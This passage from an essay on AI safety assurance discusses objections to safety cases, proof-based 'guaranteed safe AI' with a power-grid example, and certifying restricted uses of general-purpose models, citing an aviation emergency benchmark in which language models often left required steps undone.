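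They also criticise Goemans and colleagues for offering evidence but no argument for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. The objection is sound. A plan to watch for new attacks may limit the damage but doesn't make the attacks less likely, and Goemans and colleagues themselves note that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model once people have copied it.

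Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases make developers reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. An engineer assigned to argue that a system is safe has a reason to overlook evidence of danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work in any industry, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

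### Proofs about a modelled world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more demanding standard in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Goemans and colleagues describe it as a family of approaches that aim to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees with high assurance. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the AI's actions meet the specification in the modelled world.

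Suppose an AI system proposes how to run a power grid. The world model would describe the lines, generators and possible demand, and the specification would set limits on voltage. The verifier would approve a plan only if it could prove that the voltage stayed within those limits for every level of demand in the world model. Nobody would have to list the inputs that might lead the AI to propose a bad plan, because the proof is about the plan itself, regardless of the input that produced it.

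The main objection is that such a proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate. Before the Iberian blackout, a proof that assumed Spain's generators would control voltage as the rules required would have been valid for the model but not for the actual grid. Supporters can answer that a cautious model would allow for generators that break the rules, just as the definition of the recoverable set allows for every gust in an agreed range. But somebody has to think of each deviation first, and a model that allows for every deviation may rule out every useful plan.

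Applying the method to a chatbot is much harder. Proving that an answer is harmless would require a definition of harm and a model of who might read the answer and what they might do with it. The complete machines that researchers verified in the 2026 contest had at most six state variables. For the foreseeable future, the approach therefore looks most promising where engineers already have good models, such as power grids and aircraft.

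### Certifying restricted uses

A regulator can also certify only particular uses of a general-purpose model, rather than the model itself. EASA's guidance points toward this approach because it starts with an operational design domain. A general-purpose model has no such domain because it may be asked anything, but it might have one when it is used for a single job in a cockpit.

Yuan and colleagues wrote 73 simulated emergency tasks for two types of light aircraft, such as restarting an engine in flight, and took 259 safety constraints from the aircraft's handbooks. The model can only read instruments and operate controls that the simulator defines. This setup gives testers a finite list of tasks and an oracle that a pilot could check against the handbooks.

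None of the 12 language models came close to a standard that an aviation regulator would accept. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 72.6% of its runs without breaking a constraint, and succeeded in all three attempts at only 53.4% of the tasks. In two-thirds of all failed runs, the 12 models achieved the critical goals, such as getting the engine running, but left other required steps undone. They also omitted steps they carried out in other runs of the same task.

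The models had to work from memory, without the emergency procedures that a pilot would have at hand. Access to the handbook would probably raise their scores. The 73 tasks are only a sample of the emergencies that could happen in these aircraft, so even a model with a perfect score would need a further argument to show that it could handle the rest.

Restricting a general-purpose model's use gives up much of its appeal and does nothing about people who use the unrestricted version. The restriction must also be enforced in service, because a model approved for restarting engines will still respond to any other text that reaches it unless separate software limits what it can receive and which controls it can move.
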